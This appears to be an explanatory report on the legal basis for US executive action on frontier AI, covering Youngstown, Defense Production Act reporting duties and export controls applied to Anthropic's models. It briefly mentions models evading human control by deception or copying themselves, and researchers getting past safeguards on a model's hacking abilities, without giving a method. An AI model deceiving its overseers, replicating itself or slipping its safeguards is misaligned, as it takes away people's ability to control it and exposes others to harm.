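# Legal authority for US executive action on frontier AI, and how well it would hold up

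## What gives a presidential measure on AI its legal force

Congress makes federal law, and the president carries it out through departments and agencies that answer to the White House. Courts settle disputes about whether officials had the power they used. Since October 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have tried to oversee frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their day. Congress has passed no statute for that purpose, and both presidents have relied mostly on laws written for other purposes, such as supplying arms factories or keeping sensitive technology out of hostile hands.

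A president's most visible instrument is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. Presidents have issued these orders since George Washington, and serious disputes are about what a given order can make people do, not whether the president may issue one.

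### Why a president cannot simply give the order

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a president has authority over private citizens only where the Constitution or a statute grants it, and a proclamation without such a grant is "at best hortatory", meaning it is a request. Officials must follow the president's lawful instructions, but an order telling a private developer to hold back a new model until government testers have examined it would bind the developer only if it rested on such a grant.

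The Constitution alone gives the president limited authority. Article II makes the president commander in chief, grants the "executive Power" and requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Presidents who rely on Article II alone are usually dealing with the armed forces or foreign relations. Harry Truman, for example, was acting as commander in chief when he ordered the desegregation of the military in 1948. Even in foreign affairs, the president's constitutional power has limits. Richards gives the example of *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice had no domestic legal effect, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president that power.

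Most orders on domestic matters rest on a statute, and the president must meet that statute's conditions. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law for directing industry in the national defence, lets the president prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. Trump made such findings about meat and poultry in April 2020. Congress can also authorise an order after the president has issued it. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified a 1923 order creating an oil reserve in Alaska, whether or not the president had the power to include submerged land when he signed it.

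When no statute authorizes a measure, a president can still bargain with developers. The government is a large customer and can put conditions in its contracts. Officials can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI began participating in 2024, and many other leading developers did so in May 2026.

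It is harder to tell whether a company's consent is voluntary when the official who asks also has statutory power to punish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic. This is a critic's account, and the timing does not prove why OpenAI agreed. The administration describes its dealings with developers as cooperation, and both descriptions can be accurate. The vice president publicly praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

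### The steel seizure and Justice Jackson's three categories

The leading case on presidential power arose from a steel dispute during the Korean War. In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers fell out over pay and conditions, and the union eventually called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three.

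In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that presidential power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". The government did not claim that an act of Congress authorised Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Two statutes allowed seizures on certain conditions, but the government's lawyers admitted that Truman had not met them. They called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act (DPA), "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Biden used another part of the DPA for AI in 2023. Black also held that the president's constitutional role as commander in chief did not give him the power to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

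Courts today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. A president who acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress has all the power of the office plus everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges the measure carries a heavy burden. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. When a president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", limited to the president's own constitutional powers minus those of Congress over the same subject.

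Jackson then classified the steel seizure by elimination. The government conceded that no statute authorised it. Congress had not been silent either, since it had laid down three other ways to take or control property, and Truman had used none of them. That left the category in which presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the seizure could not be upheld there. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, read the same statutes as showing that Congress had funded a huge defence programme that could not run without steel, and that Truman was doing his duty to execute it.

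If a president ordered an AI model withheld without statutory authority, government lawyers would presumably argue that the order falls in the zone of twilight, since Congress has not legislated on the release of frontier models either way. They could cite Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman but believed that the president has extensive authority in a grave national emergency for which Congress has prescribed no procedure. They could also cite *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), in which the Court upheld a presidential practice of reserving public land after Congress had let at least 252 such orders stand. Challengers would reply that no comparable practice exists for AI, and that Congress has prescribed procedures for directing defence production and controlling exports, so a president who bypasses them is in about the same legal position as Truman.

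The challengers have the stronger argument, at least while the emergency is no more specific than the general danger of capable models. But they should not rely too heavily on the bills in Congress that would require testing before release. In *Youngstown*, the Court gave weight to the fact that Congress had voted down a seizure power for strikes in 1947. A bill that nobody has voted on is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants.

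Neither Biden nor Trump has tried to impose mandatory licensing on frontier AI by executive order alone. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary framework and states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) is otherwise hostile to the order, but argues that Trump could not lawfully have done more without an existing or new statute, and that the courts would have stopped a permit scheme at once.

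### The forms a measure can take, and whom each binds

An executive order binds federal officials, which is sometimes all it needs to do. In September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies have to change their documents, but the order requires nothing of companies. A presidential memorandum or proclamation needs the same legal backing as an executive order, so what the document is called matters little.

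To bind companies in general, an agency normally makes a rule under a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default steps: the agency publishes a proposal, takes and considers public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons. A final rule binds everyone it covers. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule on exports of certain chips.

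An interim final rule has the same force, but the agency issues it first and takes comments afterwards. The APA allows this for good cause, and exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from the comment process altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this form in January 2025 for Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, on exports of advanced chips and models. Exporters had to comply with most of it from 15 May, the day comments were due, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An interim rule does not lapse by itself. To pause a different one, on affiliates of blacklisted companies, BIS issued a final rule, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

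Agencies also issue guidance, which tells the public how they mean to apply a rule. Guidance does not itself create duties, but it can matter a great deal in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, yet its guidance of 31 May 2026 still described a "non-enforcement policy" towards certain licence requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This suggests that BIS had stopped applying some of the text without repealing it. If so, a later administration could start enforcing it again without writing a new rule.

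A company-specific letter binds only the company it is addressed to. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS can notify a company by "is-informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction, without public rulemaking. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this step unprecedented. Such a letter can still affect others, as it did when Anthropic withdrew the models from every user.

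A contract term binds the parties that signed it for as long as the contract runs. A voluntary agreement usually binds less, because a developer can refuse to join or can leave. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that Trump's June order does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

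### How courts check an agency

Under the APA, a court can set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, skips a required procedure, violates a constitutional right or is "arbitrary", meaning the agency cannot give a reasoned explanation for it. The president does not count as an agency and cannot be sued under the APA, so challengers sue the officials who carry out the order, much as the steel companies sued Sawyer.

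Under the rule from the 1984 *Chevron* decision, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and where Congress has plainly left a choice to the agency, they review only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that choice.

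Losing *Chevron* deference is a serious loss for borrowed statutes, because almost all of them are ambiguous about AI. For example, it is unclear whether a developer "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to a model on an American server and gets an answer. The government would likely say yes, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that reading a considerable stretch. Under *Chevron*, a judge who thought the statute unclear might have had to accept it.

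Two qualifications help the government. First, courts still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, rather than the statute. Second, the Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute behind the EAR, exempts most export-control action from the APA's rulemaking and review provisions. A challenger would respond that interpreting statutes is a judge's job with or without the APA.

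### The measures so far

The opening line of an order is a poor guide to its legal basis. Trump's order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), and the June 2026 order both begin with "the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws". Truman used almost the same words to seize the steel mills. Readers have to look further down for a named statute. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) identified the Defense Production Act as the statute that mattered in Biden's order. The table covers October 2023 to September 2026. It also draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for revocations and later orders, and on Morrison Foerster (2025) for the state-law order.

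| Date | Measure | Statute relied on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden): developers of very large models must report to the government | DPA, for the reporting duty | Bloomberg Law |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule on chips and models | ECRA | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14148 (Trump) revokes Order 14110 | None needed | Congressional Research Service |
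| May 2025 | BIS announces rescission of the Diffusion Rule | ECRA | Harvard Law Review |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Executive Order 14365: discourages state AI laws | None in the opening clause | Morrison Foerster |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Final rule on licences for chip exports | ECRA | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| From Feb 2026 | Defense Department seeks to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Procurement law | Center for American Progress |
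| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409: voluntary access to models before release | None | White House |
| 12 June 2026 | Is-informed letter to Anthropic, later withdrawn | ECRA | Harvard Law Review |
| Aug 2026 | Voluntary framework under Order 14409, reportedly complete but unpublished | None | Center for American Progress |
| 29 Sept 2026 | "Super Intelligence" order, with a separate industry accord | None in the opening clause | Compton |

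### Seven questions to put to any measure

An assessment of whether a presidential measure on AI is lawful and will last is better begun with the source of the president's power, even though a court would first consider whether the plaintiff has standing to sue.

1. Which statute does it rest on? If there is none, and no constitutional power fits, the measure binds officials and whoever agrees to it.
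2. Do the statute's words reach AI? After *Loper Bright* the agency's opinion on this does not settle the matter.
3. Did the government follow the required procedure? That means the statute's own conditions as well as the APA's, where the APA applies. Truman's lawyers found the DPA's conditions inconvenient and lost.
4. Is the step too large to take without clearer words from Congress? This is the major-questions doctrine, which also figured in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the 2026 tariff case.
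5. Does it infringe a right? Free speech is the likeliest candidate for models and their outputs, followed by the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
6. Who can sue? The company under orders may prefer to negotiate. The suit of 23 June 2026 against the Anthropic letter came from a firm called Legion Legaltech.
7. Who can undo it, and how fast? Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models with a notice to the company and a post on X, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Repealing a statute takes an act of Congress.

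## Requiring developers to report: the Defense Production Act

Most of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, consisted of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also provided for requirements on private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful AI models, or showed an intent to, and from anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for both requirements.

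The order called the models "dual-use foundation models" and defined them as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

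A developer of such a model had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them against sophisticated intruders. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. Finally, the developer had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous, and anything it had done in response. The owner of a cluster had to report only where the cluster was and how much computing power it had.

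Section 4.2 required developers to hand over test results, but it did not require a model to pass a test or a developer to wait for permission before releasing one. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, described the section as imposing "testing and reporting requirements". It is doubtful that the section required testing, since a developer with no results arguably had nothing to hand over. This matters because section 4.2 relied on a DPA power to obtain information, and a duty to run tests would have been harder to fit within that power.

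### The computing thresholds

Biden left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were covered by the reporting requirement, and set interim thresholds until the Secretary did. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

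A standard estimate shows where a model falls:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making the prediction, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) that trains on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) therefore uses about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is above the 10^26 threshold, so its developer would have had to report. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the developer would not have had to report. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens uses about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold.

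Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would reach the reporting threshold. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and the formula then counts only the parameters in use. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters at a time, training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The formula also leaves out any reinforcement learning that the developer does after the main training run, which can add a good deal of computation.

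The cluster threshold fits the model threshold fairly well. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum speed, so a month is more realistic. When Biden signed the order, a cluster of that size would have needed roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Regulators like this kind of threshold because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can yet know how dangerous the finished model will be. But training methods improve, so a model just under the threshold today may be more capable than one that was well over it two years ago. A fixed number would soon have needed revising, and the order let Commerce revise it.

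### The rule that BIS proposed

The Commerce Department started with surveys in early 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then tried to make the reporting duty permanent through regulation. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule that would have added AI reports to its existing regulations on industrial-base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires for companies in industries that matter to defence.

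Under the proposal, any American company or individual would have had to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above the reporting threshold, including activity planned for the next six months. The notices would have been due by the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

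BIS presented all this as a matter of defence supply. It argued that arms makers and the armed forces were starting to build AI models into their equipment, and that the government needed to know how many American companies could make such models, whether the models were safe and reliable, and how well the companies protected them from foreign attack. It invited comments on the quarterly schedule, the storage of the sensitive information and the thresholds.

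Mehra objects partly to the cost of reporting, because developers would need specialist staff and new systems to prepare the disclosures, and the work could delay products. But Mehra had no dollar figures, and a quarterly report is a small expense for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Storage is a more serious worry. BIS would have held, in one place, a description of how every leading American developer protects its weights, which foreign intelligence services would want to obtain. The DPA makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information collected this way, but that does little to protect the information from hackers.

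BIS never issued a final rule. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election, and Trump had already promised to repeal Biden's order. He revoked it in January 2025, which ended the instruction to the Commerce Department but did not change the underlying statute. Another administration could therefore send out surveys or propose the rule again without waiting for Congress, if the DPA was in force at the time.

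### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information from any person, require reports and records, and inspect premises, so far as this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

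Section 705 supports the Act's other powers. Those powers let the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones (Title I), pay companies to expand production (Title III), and use a few other tools such as industry-wide voluntary agreements (Title VII). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that section 705 is there because a president may need detailed knowledge of what American industry can do to use those powers properly. A demand for information therefore has to help with using one of those powers, or with an industry study.

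Both routes depend on the Act's definition of "national defense". The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, but it does not list AI. Critical infrastructure includes systems, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which under the Act includes economic security and public health.

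### An industrial survey or a safety regulation?

The government's case starts with these broad words. Even Mehra, who thinks that section 4.2 was unlawful, concedes that the language of section 705 would give the president considerable discretion over what AI developers must report. Section 4.2 also borrowed the DPA's vocabulary. Its stated purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability" of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. On that view, test results are facts about supply, because a model that fails unpredictably, or whose weights a foreign state has already copied, is not a dependable supply. Similarly, the government could surely ask ammunition makers how many of their shells fail to explode.

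Presidents of both parties have also read "national defense" broadly. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that administrations have used an "ever-expanding definition" to subsidise industries they favour. Biden used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby-formula ingredients. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration put $42 million of DPA money towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, relying on a presidential finding that gas capacity is critical to defence operations.

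This record will not carry much weight in court. Energy production has been in the statutory definition since 1980, so the pipeline has a basis in the text that AI lacks. Subsidies also don't compel anyone, so few people have reason to sue over them, and judges have rarely had to decide how far the definition extends. But the record does make it awkward for either party's lawyers to argue for a narrow reading later.

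The case against section 4.2 is that the reports did not serve the DPA's purpose. Congress limited section 705 to information that helps to administer the Act, which is meant to ensure that the country can obtain what it needs for defence. Mehra illustrates this purpose with the Act's history: Korean War contracts, minerals for the stockpile, rare earths and microelectronics under Reagan, and vaccines and ventilators during the pandemic. AI was not scarce when Biden signed the order, and Mehra cites more than $214 billion in AI revenue over the following year. No agency was about to place a priority order for a language model or subsidise its production, so the reports look like preparation for future safety rules that Congress had not authorised.

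That is a good argument, and it is strongest against the requirement to report red-team results. Mehra's supporting evidence is weaker. Mehra quotes the order's concerns about fraud, bias, disinformation and lost jobs, and concludes that Biden was using a defence statute against general social harms. But those passages come from the order's opening statements of policy, which cover the whole of a very wide-ranging document. Until official testing guidance was ready, section 4.2 singled out tests concerning biological weapons, software exploits, influence over events, and models that copy themselves. At least the first two are ordinary national security subjects. Mehra also suggests that the order singled out the models that used the most computing power because of concerns about market concentration or ethics, but the reason could equally be that those models would be the most useful to an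 army.

The phrase "in his discretion" is probably the government's best argument on the question of purpose. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress seems to have left the president to decide whether a given report is "necessary or appropriate", but judges decide, as a question of law, what counts as "national defense" or as administering the Act.

A separate dispute is whether section 705 can support a permanent reporting duty or only a survey with a beginning and an end. The president may "require such reports and the keeping of such records", and may do so by regulation, which suggests a continuing obligation. But the same subsection requires the president to make sure that officials define the "scope and purpose" of each "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" beforehand, and that no adequate data are available from another agency. Those words fit a particular inquiry much better than an open-ended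 quarterly report.

The condition about other agencies could be harder to meet now than in 2023, because of the voluntary testing at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If Commerce revived the reporting duty, a developer could argue that Commerce already has the test results it wants. The government would need to show that the voluntary results are incomplete or unreliable, or that some developers have not taken part. It probably could, but it would have to build that record first.

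No court ruled on section 4.2 before Trump revoked it, so any estimate of how it would have fared is partly a guess. The reports on computing clusters look safe, since industrial surveys are meant to cover the location and capacity of industrial facilities. Questions about who holds model weights and how they protect them are nearly as safe. Requiring red-team results is defensible if the tests concern weapons and cyberattacks, but doubtful if they concern bias or misinformation. The quarterly schedule would have been the easiest part to challenge, although BIS could have avoided most of the problem by sending a new survey every year with a stated purpose.

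Mehra is closer to this position than the brief's criticism of Biden suggests. Citing *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), an appeals-court decision about a Clinton order on government contractors, Mehra argues that a president must show a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. (The court struck down the order because it conflicted with federal labour law, so its remarks on this point are only guidance.) For AI, Mehra would require a concrete link to defence capabilities, a specific threat and a tangible defence need. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order that made developers disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. A president could reissue much of section 4.2 on those terms with a different preamble.

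Mehra's list of lawful alternatives also includes requiring developers to train their models to counter hostile uses of AI. That would be a bolder use of the DPA than anything in section 4.2. Section 705 lets the government obtain information from developers, but it probably doesn't let the government dictate what they train their models to do.

### A statute that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress periodically renews it. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025. Most of the Act then lapsed for six weeks, until Trump signed a funding law on 12 November (date from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, 2025). That law revived those provisions until 30 January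 2026, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026.

The latest extension is shorter still. On 2 September 2026 Trump signed another stopgap funding law, as Smith reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Act was therefore still in force in the first week of December, but due to expire within days. Congress had not settled its 2027 spending bills by late November, as Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026), so another short extension seems more likely than a long one. Congress could instead renew the Act through the annual defence policy bill, as it did in 2018.

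Four sections of the Act never expire, but Section 705 is not one of them. The first bars the president from using the Act to impose wage or price controls without Congress's approval. The second protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act that later turns out to be invalid. The third covers voluntary agreements among companies and gives them some protection from antitrust law. The fourth covers the government's review of foreign investments.

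Section 705 gives the president the power to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so the government could argue that this power outlives the rest of the Act by two years. A challenger would answer that the expiry clause ends nearly all of Title VII and makes no exception for section 705. Even if the government won that argument, the information must still help to administer the Act, and once the main powers have lapsed there is little left to administer beyond checking that companies complied with earlier orders. A new demand for reports from AI developers would therefore be very vulnerable to legal challenge.

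If BIS had made its rule final, one of the quarterly notices would have been due on 15 October 2025, in the middle of the Act's lapse. A developer that sent nothing would have had a respectable defence, and BIS would have struggled to threaten anyone with prosecution. The duty would presumably have resumed when Congress restored the Act in November, but developers can easily wait out a regulator that has to stop and start with the federal budget.

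Presidents can sometimes find substitutes for the Act when it lapses. It also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that reproduced some of its provisions, as Mehra recounts. Bush signed the order on 8 January 1991, about a week before the fighting in the Gulf War began, to keep military supplies moving. A president who used an executive order to keep AI reports coming in would need another statute that allowed it.

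### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), now in the House, would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The bill would renumber section 705 as section 305. Its most visible change to the section would be to raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to supply information and for officials who disclose confidential information. Either amount would matter little to a frontier developer, whose executives would worry more about the possible prison term. The bill would also forbid the president to use the information power to obtain sensitive personal data. This would hardly affect reports about training runs, though it might limit what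 the government could ask about individual employees with access to a model's weights.

The bill would keep the Act's central wording, which lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, so the dispute over section 4.2 would remain open. Two other changes in the bill would affect that dispute, in opposite directions. One would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, disasters and public health emergencies. That would narrow what the president can do under Title I, and therefore what information the president can claim to need in ordinary times.

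The other would set up a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology inside the interagency committee that helps to coordinate the DPA. It would analyse how new technologies affect activities essential to national defence, and the bill names artificial intelligence among the fields it must consider. A president who wanted to revive Biden's reporting requirement could then argue that the subcommittee needs the reports to do its work, and that collecting them is part of administering the Act. Opponents would reply that Congress had created a study group, and would have said so if it had meant to create a reporting regime for AI. They could add that the same bill expressly adds public health emergencies to the definition of national defence but does not add AI.

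## Restricting access to models and remote computing: export-control law

The Defense Production Act lets officials get information about a model, while export-control law lets them stop a company from supplying one to foreigners. They can use export-control law in a single afternoon, and its penalties are much heavier. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the Act has no expiry date. ECRA is therefore the obvious choice, among statutes written for other purposes, for a president who thinks that a model already on the market is dangerous. In June 2026 the Trump administration used it against two models from Anthropic. In November the administration used it much more conventionally, to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

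### When a company needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company normally needs a licence only if it exports an item the regulations cover, or makes a similar transaction involving one, and the regulations require a licence for that transaction.

The export-control regulations apply to "items", which are commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a machine tool is a commodity and the drawings for it are technology. The regulations cover almost every item in the United States, American items wherever they are, and some foreign items that contain American parts or were made with American technology. They do not cover published information.

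An export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending the item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its use or user within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer studies controlled drawings in a Texas office, the employer is treated as having exported them to India.

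Most items need no licence for most destinations. BIS keeps a control list in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the licence requirement depends on the entry and the destination country. BIS can also require a licence because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, even if the item is not on the list. It usually does this by public rule, but it can also impose the requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

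### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Commerce counted access by any foreign person as one of these transactions, whether by a customer in Paris or an Anthropic employee in San Francisco. The restriction exempted only American citizens, lawful residents and companies incorporated in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

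The immediate cause was a warning from another American company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Researchers had found a way past the safeguards meant to keep users from Fable's hacking abilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow gap. It said the gap exposed a handful of minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

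A court might not need to settle that dispute. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on how dangerous a technology is. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal theory behind the letter, but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. The letter's problems are mostly about what the text of the statute and the regulations covers.

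On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said he did so because Anthropic had dealt with the risks behind the original restriction. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, a week after a customer sued and before any court had ruled on them.

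### Is a model a controlled item?

Commerce took the new step of naming the models themselves as the controlled items. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, as ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced that rule. Mayer Brown points out that if Commerce meant the whole model, and not just its weights or source code, it was treating an AI model as controlled technology for the first time.

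The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can cover both a model's weights and the software that runs them, so the novelty of the technology is a weak objection to controlling it. The government also did not need an entry on the control list, because the end-use provision that Commerce cited applies to "any item subject to the EAR", listed or not.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the letter suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument looks weak for the models themselves, because the public could put questions to Fable but could not download it, and Anthropic guards the weights closely. The exclusion still creates a problem for the government. If using Fable online reveals the model to the user, then Anthropic had already revealed it to every customer before the letter arrived, which makes the claim that Anthropic had published it considerably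 stronger.

It also matters whether weights are technology or software, because releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but releasing object code is not. Object code is the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. Weights are similar in that they are billions of numbers nobody can read. But BIS classified them as technology in the Diffusion Rule, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay take the same view. That classification is probably right, because the weights record what the developer learned in training. If it is wrong, Anthropic could give a full copy of its weights to a foreign employee in San Francisco without making a deemed export. Sending the copy to London would be an export either way.

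### Weights and answers

Model weights are the easiest part of the government's case. A developer that sends them to a server abroad has exported them, just as if it had sent technical drawings. But customers of an online model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would affect hardly anyone except the developer's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers who were needed to fix the safeguards, and that in the long run it would make it hard to hire skilled foreign workers.

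A model's answers do leave the server. Rozenshtein argues that an answer could itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations cover, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This argument does not depend on whether using a model reveals the model. If a developer's system sends controlled technical instructions to someone in Moscow, it probably should not matter whether a model or an engineer wrote them.

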